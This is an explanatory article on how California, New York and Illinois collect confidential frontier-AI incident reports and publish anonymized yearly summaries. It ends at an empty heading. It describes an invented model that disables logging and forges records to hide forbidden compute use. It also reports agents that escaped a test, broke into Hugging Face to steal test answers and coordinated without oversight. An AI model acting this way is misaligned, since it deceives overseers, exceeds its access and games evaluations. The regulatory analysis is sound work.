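# How regulators publish anonymized summaries of confidential AI safety reports

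## What AI developers report in confidence and why the public gets a summary

Frontier AI models are the largest general-purpose AI systems, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents, and few companies train them. Since January 2026, a California law has required those companies to report certain serious safety incidents to the state. These reports are confidential. The state instead publishes a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out anything that would identify a company. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's first summary is due in 2028.

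Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state keeps some means of checking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had set out that approach three months earlier, at Newsom's request. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's purpose as producing evidence, since lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait.

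### Who files, and what they file

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. The Act covers any frontier developer, meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that figure. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

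Three kinds of confidential report come out of these companies. The first is the incident report, which every frontier developer must file with the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) after a "critical safety incident". The Act recognizes four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The filing itself is short:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
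- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The list has no separate item for the model's name, the cause, the losses or the repair, although a developer can include any of these in its statement. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such requirements are too thin to inform anyone's decisions. They wrote after OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They wanted to know how hard the environment had been to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it, but a developer could complete all four items without answering any of these questions.

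The developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to warn an appropriate police or public safety authority, which need not be Cal OES. The Act allows a developer that learns more later to amend its report but does not require it to. Before the bill passed, business groups complained that a company may not have all the facts within 15 days. If they are right, some of the reports Cal OES holds at the end of a year will be initial accounts that developers never corrected.

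The public can also report incidents through the same portal, which is linked from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Smaller developers are also required to report, but the Act's civil penalty for failing to do so, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers.

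The second kind of report is the internal-use summary, which only large developers must submit. AI companies use their newest models themselves, often before anyone else can, to write software and do research. If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk from that use, it must send Cal OES a summary of the assessment. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must send summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

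The Act does not provide for a public summary of this second stream. The clause that lets officials pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government does not mention internal-use summaries either. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions of this sort confusing, because internal use may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security. They also point out that if a company has to report only when it has done an assessment, and no rule says how thorough an assessment must be, it has an incentive to assess less so that it can report less.

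The third stream is reports from covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against these employees for telling the state Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company does not write these reports and may not know they exist. Contractors lost this protection late in the bill's passage, so outside testers are not covered. The Attorney General summarizes the employees' reports each year, separately from Cal OES's summaries.

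All three streams are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law, so a journalist has no right under that law to get an incident report.

### One incident in four forms

Suppose that a company called Larkspur trains a model called Heron. Both are invented, and so is the incident in the table.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Full filing | Larkspur reports an incident on 3 March 2027. It qualifies because Heron deceived its developer to get round monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. While rewriting internal software, Heron switched off a logging tool and wrote false entries for eleven hours to hide its use of a computing cluster that was off limits. Internal use: yes. |
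| Redacted record | Larkspur reports an incident on 3 March 2027. Heron deceived its developer to get round monitoring. While [withheld], Heron switched off [withheld] and wrote false entries for [withheld]. Internal use: yes. |
| Anonymized account | A developer reported that a model in internal use had switched off a monitoring tool and written false records to hide its use of computers that were off limits. |
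| One unit in a total | Incidents reviewed in 2027: 5. Deception of the developer: 4. Associated with internal use: 3. |

A *redacted* document is a single record with some content withheld. An *anonymized* one omits anything that would identify the firm or person. *Aggregated* information combines reports into totals or categories, so readers can't see any single report. Each can occur without the others, though people tend to confuse them. The redacted record above names the company but hides how the incident happened. The anonymized account explains what happened without naming the company, and an engineer at a rival company would learn far more from it. A table with one row of totals per company would be aggregated but not anonymous. SB 53 calls for a report that is anonymized and aggregated. A bare total like the one in the last row meets that description, but readers would learn very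 little about Heron from it.

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish themselves, such as their safety frameworks, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of a redacted framework can at least see that material is missing, while a yearly total doesn't show them where details were left out.

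### The reasons for confidentiality

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to the writings of public officials, and a law that limits this right must include findings that justify the limit. Section 6 of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, justifies the secrecy of all three streams on the ground that publishing the reports could endanger the public or get in the way of the response to an incident.

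A description of an open security hole helps attackers while the developer is still closing it, but most responses should be over by the time a yearly report appears. The danger to public safety can last longer. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models too, so a flaw that one developer has repaired may remain open elsewhere. Both concerns are about technical detail, so neither is an obvious reason to withhold a company's name or the fact that an incident took place.

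Section 6 doesn't mention trade secrets or reputation. Elsewhere, the Act requires Cal OES to keep trade secrets out of its yearly report, and they were important to the bill's critics. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued in a joint letter that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the internal-use summaries from within Cal OES, and they cited the California Report as a warning against "this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted doesn't support this well, because it is about publishing the details of concrete vulnerabilities and begins by saying that general details of risks can be made public without harming security. Bommasani and colleagues think that a company can give commercial secrets to the government at little risk, provided the government's own security is good. The sound part of the letter's argument is therefore its concern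 about security at Cal OES.

Another common reason for confidentiality is candor, because people may report more if the report cannot hurt them. The model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports for the US aviation regulator. SB 53 requires developers to report, which should weaken the argument. However, Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory systems, such as the one for vaccine reactions. The Legislature did not rely on candor in section 6.

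The Act also opens with findings that favor disclosure. According to these findings, public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from access to information about what frontier models can do, greater transparency can advance accountability and competition, and mandatory reporting is necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. Most of this is compatible with section 6, because the finding specifically about critical safety incidents mentions only reporting them to the government, and the public can read what developers publish themselves. A yearly summary is harder to reconcile with "timely." If Cal OES reviews an incident in the week after one report appears, the public may wait nearly twelve months for a report that includes it, and then only as part of a total.

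Secrecy also hampers lawmakers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled SB 53, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. At the same hearing, a Cal OES official said that the Hugging Face break-in had not met the threshold for a report, so what people know about it comes largely from the companies involved and the outside investigators OpenAI chose to let in. Arnold and Llerena accept that worries about dangerous information and leaked intellectual property are real, but they still argue for open discussion where possible, because many of the best questions about the incident came from academics, rival companies' staff and skeptics online, most of whom would never see a confidential filing.

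### From the California Report to the Act

Proposals to report AI safety information to government predate SB 53. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give sensitive commercial details to government alone and share information about risks more widely, with names removed where a report might damage a reputation. The paper acknowledged that readers could sometimes still identify the developer. That same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made redacted versions of developers' safety records public. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for the study that became the California Report.

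That report, published in June 2025, draws its case for incident reporting from medicine, transport and cybersecurity. No safety policy prevents every bad outcome, so someone has to collect reports of what goes wrong once models are in use. A regulator that collects incidents does not have to guess every possible harm in advance, and combined reports from several companies can expose a weakness that their systems share. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a few tightly defined harms, because systems that ask for too much have made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones, and then revising the criteria as reports come in. They would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They also warn that someone has to read all the reports. Running mandatory cyber-incident reporting at the federal level is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

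The California Report discusses secrecy only briefly. It says that reports to government can be confidential to protect proprietary information, and that agencies might have authority to share anonymized findings with "other industry stakeholders" who could benefit, meaning other companies. Its chapter on transparency argues for informing the public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm, but it does not connect that argument to incident reports.

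As of July 2025, SB 53 would have sent incident reports only to the Attorney General. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that people in a position to respond to a risk might never hear of it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add an anonymized and aggregated public summary that would not reveal trade secrets, who had made a report, or which developer it concerned. The committee supported its objection by quoting the California Report on reducing "information asymmetries between government and industry". A public summary does little to close that gap, and the committee was worried about decisionmakers, so the general public seems to have been an additional audience.

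The July bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments on their own websites. By September, it instead required them to send confidential summaries to Cal OES, which had also replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of incident reports. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the switch to confidentiality among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

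## What California, New York and Illinois require the state to report

The amendments of September 2025 also split the public summary among three agencies. Under the July draft, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that month, the Attorney General alone would have written a yearly report on critical safety incidents, employees' reports, and the audits that large developers were to undergo from 2030. The final Act has no audits. Cal OES reports on incidents, the Attorney General reports on what covered employees have disclosed, and the California Department of Technology reports on whether the Act's definitions need updating.

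The California Department of Technology's report starts in January 2027, like the other two, but it covers definitions rather than incidents. The Department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and only the Legislature can act on its advice. The Department took public comments through a web form until the end of May 2026 rather than working from confidential filings. It told people to leave out anything confidential and warned that it might publish all the responses with the commenters' names. "Critical safety incident" is not one of the three definitions, so the Act does not require anyone to advise each year on whether the state is collecting the right incidents.

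### What goes into the Cal OES report

Section 22757.13(g) of the Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces as part of the Act, requires Cal OES to produce a report each year with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since the preceding report. The Act has no other requirement about the report's content, and this one leaves Cal OES a lot of discretion.

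The deadline for the Cal OES report is also slightly ambiguous. The Department of Technology must finish "on or before" 1 January 2027, but Cal OES must report "beginning" on that date, which arguably allows any day in 2027. The state's online register of agency reports supports a stricter reading, since its entry for this report, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a due date of 1 January for every year from 2027 to 2038.

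Which yearly report includes an incident depends on when Cal OES reviewed it, and the Act sets no deadline for a review. If a developer files in November and Cal OES reviews the filing in January, the incident belongs in the following year's report. Cal OES may also review reports from the public, and any critical safety incident it reviews this way should be in the yearly report too.

The Act does not require any particular figure, such as the number of incidents, the number of each of the four kinds, or the number of developers that filed. Cal OES could publish a table, a few paragraphs of general description, or both. The Act also has no instruction for a year without incidents. Since Cal OES must "produce a report" every year, it should presumably publish one that gives the total as zero. The first year could well have no incidents, since the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold.

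The Act defines twelve terms, but not "anonymized" or "aggregated". Without a definition of "aggregated", no rule sets how many incidents Cal OES must combine. The missing definition of "anonymized" matters more, because only that word keeps a company's name out of the report. It could conceivably refer only to the people involved, but Cal OES has good reason to read it as covering companies. According to the committee's July analysis, the summaries would not reveal "which large developer the report concerns", and the enacted clause is almost the same as the one the committee was describing.

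### What Cal OES must leave out

Cal OES may not include information that "would compromise" a developer's trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety, or U.S. national security. It must also leave out anything that another federal or state law forbids it to publish.

The Act justifies keeping the original filings secret on the ground that releasing them *could* do damage, but it bans from the yearly report only information that *would* do damage, which is a fairly demanding test. The clause doesn't require Cal OES to cut every detail that carries some conceivable risk, though a cautious official might. Cal OES makes that judgment, and it doesn't have to tell readers that it has left something out. The Act gives developers no right to see a draft or object to it.

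The ban applies to the yearly report itself, so legislators and the Governor get the same trimmed version as everyone else. However, the Act also lets Cal OES send them individual incident reports, and it need only "strongly consider" the risks to the same four interests when doing so. A legislator could therefore receive a full incident report in March and, the following January, a yearly report that by law omits most of it.

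### The Attorney General's report on employees

Section 22757.14(d) similarly requires the Attorney General to send the Legislature and the Governor a report with anonymized and aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. The list of exclusions has one addition, the "confidentiality of a covered employee" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

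Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer submits, but the Act contains no equivalent requirement for the Attorney General, which could affect how many reports are counted. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review. If another agency examines a call, it is unclear whether the Attorney General has "reviewed" it. The Act also protects employees who report to a federal authority or a manager inside the company, and the Attorney General may never hear of those reports.

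The two state reports will count different things. An employee can report a developer for breaking the Act, for example by failing to publish a safety framework, when no incident has occurred. An employee and a company can also report the same event separately. Suppose Cal OES publishes a total of one incident and the Attorney General publishes a total of one employee report. Larkspur, the invented company from the earlier example, and one of its engineers may both have reported Heron's deception. Or Larkspur may have reported one incident and the engineer another that the company had concealed. Readers couldn't tell which had happened, though the second possibility is much more worrying.

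Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have held both sets of reports and could have compared them. Now the two agencies would have to cooperate to compare them. The Act lets either agency pass incident reports and employees' reports to "appropriate state agencies", but it doesn't require them to match their records before they publish.

### The missing report on internal use

No agency has to report on the internal-use summaries. The gap seems to result from the switch to confidentiality in September 2025. Before then, developers were going to publish these assessments themselves, so the public did not need a summary from the state, and the amendments did not require one.

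Cal OES could probably still publish the number of summaries it received and the number of large developers that sent at least one. The need-to-know rule on these summaries plainly rules out publishing their contents, but it does not seem to cover those figures. Since a developer that makes no assessment owes no summary, a low number would be an early sign that the duty was producing little.

Without such figures, the yearly report can give only an indirect view of internal use. Cal OES could publish how many incidents were associated with internal use. Readers would then learn something about internal use that went wrong, but not what companies had concluded from their assessments.

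### How the report becomes public

SB 53 requires Cal OES to transmit its report to the Legislature and the Governor "pursuant to Section 9795". Under subdivision (d) of that section, as given in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, a state agency must also post its report on its own website. The California State Assembly's *SB 259*, an analysis of another bill, describes a website duty under the same subdivision. The clause in SB 53 does not itself require website posting or describe the report as public.

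SB 53's clause on Cal OES cites "Section 9795" without naming the Government Code, although the clauses on the Attorney General and the Department of Technology do name it. Read literally, the citation would refer to the Business and Professions Code, where the clause appears. The July draft had the same omission. It should make no difference, because Section 9795 of the Government Code applies to any report that a state agency must by law submit to the members of either house generally, and so would cover the Cal OES report even if SB 53 didn't mention it.

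Under the same section, Cal OES must send electronic copies of the report to the Legislative Counsel, who is the Legislature's lawyer, and to the Assembly's Chief Clerk and the Senate's Secretary. Individual members get a summary of at most one page and receive the full report only if they ask for it. Many legislators may therefore read only a one-page summary of a report that itself summarizes short filings. The section sets no deadline for Cal OES to post the full report.

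If Cal OES failed to post the report, a member of the public could probably get it with a records request. The Public Records Act requires agencies to provide a record unless it is exempt, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2927* (2006). SB 53 exempts only the three kinds of confidential reports. The yearly report is not one of them, because Cal OES writes it, and the findings that justify the secrecy don't mention it either.

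This is an inference from the wording, but the July analysis supports it. The committee said that the amendments would require the Attorney General "to publish" the summary, but the clause it was describing, like the final one, only required sending it to the Legislature and the Governor. The committee evidently thought that this was enough to make the summary public.

The inference is weaker for Cal OES's working papers. The agency will presumably calculate its totals from a table with a row for each incident. SB 53 doesn't exempt such a table by name, so a journalist might ask for it. A developer would answer that a table copied from exempt filings must also be exempt, or the exemption would be worthless. The developer has the better argument where the rows repeat the filings, but its argument is weaker where they record only Cal OES's own decisions, such as the category it chose.

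### Incidents reported to the federal government instead

SB 53 lets developers satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following federal ones. Under subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 (codified text on CounselStack), Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal document must set incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

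A developer that wants to use the designated document declares its intent to Cal OES. From then on, it complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard counts as violating California law. This arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation, which it must do if the federal document no longer qualifies.

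This spares companies from reporting the same incident twice, but it could leave some incidents out of the yearly report. Cal OES reports on the incidents it has reviewed, and it can't review a filing that went only to a federal agency. Suppose Cal OES counts five incidents in one year, three of them at Larkspur, and Larkspur then declares that it will report to a federal agency instead. If every company has as many incidents the next year, the published total will still fall from five to two, and readers might think safety has improved. A member of the public could still report one of Larkspur's incidents to Cal OES, though that is unlikely if the incident happened inside the company.

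The Act doesn't require Cal OES to publish the declarations or mention them in its report. It could easily do so, for example by giving the number of developers that used the federal route during the year. A designation must be a regulation, so readers can check California's published regulations to see whether the route is open before comparing totals from different years.

Federal law and federal contracts could also keep some incidents out of the count. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. For instance, if a military contract forbade a developer to tell anyone about an incident, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the incident to California.

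### New York's wider report

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature rewrote it in early 2026, largely on the Californian model, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive the filings and must produce a yearly report starting on 1 January 2028.

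The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, and it repeats the Californian clause about anonymized and aggregated information and the same exclusions. It then adds three things that the report must include:

- any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models
- recommended updates to the law, if there are any
- developments relevant to the law's purposes

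The first addition could change the report a good deal. The words "anonymized and aggregated" apply only to information about reviewed incidents, so the office could discuss an incident that is already public and name the company. It could also describe general patterns in the internal-use summaries, as long as it respected the exclusions. It presumably couldn't use this item to identify a company from a confidential filing, since that would make the anonymization requirement pointless. California's clause neither forbids nor expressly permits such additional material.

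The New York office's power to recommend changes addresses a gap in California's law. The office will have read the incident reports, and it can tell the legislature if the definition of an incident leaves out important events.

New York's report goes to nine people: the governor, the temporary president of the Senate, the speaker of the Assembly, the minority leader of each house, and the chair and ranking member of one technology or science committee in each house. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not refer to another law that would put the report on a website.

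A records request might not solve the problem. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's freedom-of-information law, and a separate sentence exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity". That sentence ends a paragraph about sharing individual filings with other agencies, so it most likely refers to those filings, but read alone it could also cover the office's yearly report to the governor. The narrower reading is better, because the law's stated purposes include giving the public "timely and accurate information". Even if the exemption does cover the yearly report, it only lets the office refuse requests, and the office can still publish the report. The office can also make rules on further reporting or publication if it finds that they would help safety and transparency, and it could use this power to settle the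 question before 2028.

New York also has a federal route, but a developer that uses it must send the state office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. New York is the only one of the three states with this requirement. The office would then still have the incidents to review and count.

### Illinois, with audits and a later start

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the state's emergency management agency to write the reports in consultation with the Attorney General. The first report is due by 1 January 2029 and could cover two years, since developers have to report incidents from 2027.

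Illinois requires nearly the same contents as New York, including the recommendations and whatever the agency considers relevant. Developers file with both the agency and the Attorney General, and the report must cover incidents that either of them has reviewed. As in New York, the exclusions protect trade secrets but not the broader class of confidential business information, a term the Illinois legislature used elsewhere in the law to describe what auditors may see. A company that wanted the agency to leave out ordinary commercial details would need to show that they were trade secrets or that another law protected them.

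Illinois's yearly report goes to the General Assembly and the Governor. Morrison Foerster calls it a "public report", but the clause that creates it does not call it public or mention a website. As in California, the list of exemptions supports the view that the report is public. Illinois exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments, unredacted audit reports, auditors' papers and covered employees' reports from its Freedom of Information Act, but does not exempt the yearly report.

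Illinois kept the independent audits that California dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit themselves. The agency could use these audits in its own report but doesn't have to.

Illinois also limits the federal route to laws or documents that require comparable independent audits, so one that satisfied California and New York might not qualify there. If one did qualify, developers would not have to send the state copies of their federal filings, and Illinois's total could shrink in the same way as California's.

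Adding the three states' totals together could count the same incident more than once, because a developer whose model is used in all three may have to report it to each. The reports don't name companies, so nobody outside government could remove the duplicates. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers registered with them, so readers of their reports will know which large companies could have contributed to a total. California's SB 53 does not provide for such a list.

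### The duties side by side

| | California: incidents | California: employees' reports | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | Cal OES | Attorney General | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, consulting the Attorney General |
| First report | Beginning 1 January 2027 | Beginning 1 January 2027 | Beginning 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
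| Required content | Anonymized, aggregated information on reviewed incidents | Anonymized, aggregated information on reviewed employees' reports | Anonymized, aggregated information on reviewed incidents; relevant safety information; recommended updates; developments | Same as New York |
| Must leave out | Anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other law forbids | The same, plus anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality | Same as California's incident report | Same as California's incident report |
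| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Legislature and Governor | Governor and eight legislative leaders and committee members | General Assembly and Governor |
| Duty to post online | Yes, through Government Code section 9795 | Yes, through the same section | None in the RAISE Act | None in the report clause |
| Internal-use summaries | No report required | Not covered | Office may discuss them as relevant information | Agency may discuss them as relevant information |
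| State gets copies under the federal route | No | Does not apply | Yes | No |

California had not published its first report as of August 2026. The state's register showed no filing from Cal OES, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed none from the Attorney General. Cal OES's web page *Reports to the Legislature* had no AI incident report either, but it listed reports on earthquake warnings, power shutoffs and school cybersecurity, so it is a sensible place to look for the new one after 1 January 2027.

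## Deciding which events are counted

AI companies will make most of the decisions that determine how many incidents appear in Cal OES's yearly report. If a company doesn't notice an event, or decides that it falls outside the legal definition, Cal OES will probably never receive a report of it.

### From event to total

| Step | Who decides | How an event can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves, or someone steals or misuses it | Nobody | The model is too small to be a frontier model |
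| Someone discovers the event | Usually the developer | The developer's monitoring misses it |
| Someone judges whether it qualifies | The developer | The developer concludes that it falls outside the definition |
| The developer files a report | The developer | It uses a federal route instead, or breaks the law |
| Cal OES reviews the report | Cal OES | The report came from the public, and Cal OES chooses not to review it |
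| Cal OES counts the incident | Cal OES | Cal OES disagrees that it qualifies, or treats it as part of another incident |

Incidents can take a long time to discover. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, September 2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for monitoring, so a company that watches its models less closely may have fewer incidents to report.

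It is also unclear when the 15-day deadline starts. The Act counts from the day the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A developer that finds something odd in its logs may need weeks to work out whether the model was deceiving it, and could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until then. Cal OES could reasonably reply that this reading would reward slow investigations.

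The developer alone then judges whether the event qualifies. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. Developers have little official help with the decision. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page doesn't explain what qualifies and refers visitors to the text of the bill. The Act doesn't require a developer to tell Cal OES about events it considered and rejected, or to keep a list of them.

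*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation soon after the Act passed, makes a related criticism. It points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outsiders do have one source of information about how companies decide which events count, which is the safety framework that a large developer publishes. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and a developer that doesn't follow its framework breaks the Act.

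The Act's wording on deadlines could keep the most serious incidents out of the total. The duty to report within 15 days is "subject to" the 24-hour rule for warning the authorities of imminent danger, and a developer might read this to mean that calling the police replaces reporting to Cal OES. The developer probably has to do both, because the Act requires a report of "any" critical safety incident and it would be odd to exempt the most dangerous ones.

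Cal OES has to review developers' reports but not the public's. The public includes victims, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the break-in. The portal has to collect the same four items from everyone, including two that a victim often couldn't know: the reasons the event qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use.

The yearly report covers reviewed incidents, not received reports. The Act doesn't say what happens if Cal OES reviews a filing and decides that the event didn't qualify, but presumably it should leave the event out. A cautious developer could therefore report a borderline event that never appears in the total. The Act also encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but all four parts of the definition require a frontier model, so strictly speaking these voluntary reports don't belong in the total either.

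### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under the Act, as AGORA reproduces it, any of the following is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
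3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

An incident involving stolen weights or loss of control counts if it injures even one person. Catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, and the Act excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

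The wording leaves some doubt about how much harm has to occur when a catastrophic risk materializes. On a strict reading, the harm itself must pass one of the two thresholds, while on a looser reading, any harm would count if it came from a danger that could have ended in catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena read the clause strictly, which fits the wording better. But they point out that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns nothing it wouldn't have known anyway.

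A late amendment limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. As a result, if a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES. The theft would become a critical safety incident only if it led to an injury, perhaps a year later. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed.

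Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, but it has the most conditions, and an event must meet them all. Deceiving a customer or another company does not count, because the model must deceive the developer. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may need more information to tell whether a model was really deceptive or whether catastrophic risk has increased. They argue that incident reporting is meant to produce that information, so the law should not require it before anyone files a report.

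### A wider definition for employees

SB 53 contains a second definition of a critical safety incident in its protections for covered employees, which are part of the state's Labor Code. This definition covers all foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size. It also counts tampering with or stealing model weights as an incident when the only result is damage to or loss of property, but loss of control must still cause death or bodily injury to count.

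Suppose that a thief copies the weights of a small model from Larkspur, the invented company, and uses it to destroy a hospital's records without hurting anyone. This would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but Larkspur would not have to report it to Cal OES, both because the model is too small and because nobody was injured. The stolen weights are arguably lost property too, in which case the theft alone would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code.

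The wider definition affects the Attorney General's figures indirectly, since employees don't have to allege an incident to be protected. It helps determine who is a covered employee, so it may protect someone whose job is to guard the weights of a smaller model. The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk, which affects what employees may report, also covers all foundation models. The Attorney General could therefore receive warnings about dangers that Cal OES would never count.

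### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks when its agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that the state considered the incident below the threshold.

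Nobody was injured, so the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply. The agents' conduct matches the Act's description of catastrophic risk quite well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the financial harm was limited, and on the strict reading it had to exceed $1 billion to qualify.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions in July and found some doubt about each:

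- **Deception of the developer.** The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting round its restrictions. On the other hand, they may simply have used every means available, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking in a closed environment. It hadn't planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
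- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think that this is the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in AI make its actions potentially more consequential, and the break-in was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

The last point is debatable. A model finding an unknown flaw, escaping and attacking a real company on its own seems fairly good evidence that a larger attack is possible. Under the Act, the risk must have increased, but the Act doesn't define the baseline. If the baseline is what people believed about the models before the test, the break-in arguably qualifies.

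In August, OpenAI staff also told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This makes the loss of oversight look worse, but agents can coordinate without deceiving anyone.

Other developers would benefit from knowing which condition the state thought was missing. If it was deception, a similar attack by agents that also falsified their logs might count. If it was increased catastrophic risk, very few events short of a disaster would count.

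In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, saying that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). A company can be liable for an event that it had no duty to report, so the lawsuit is consistent with the state's view of the reporting threshold. But the official count may leave out a break-in that the state considers serious enough to sue over.

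### Anthropic's visa applications

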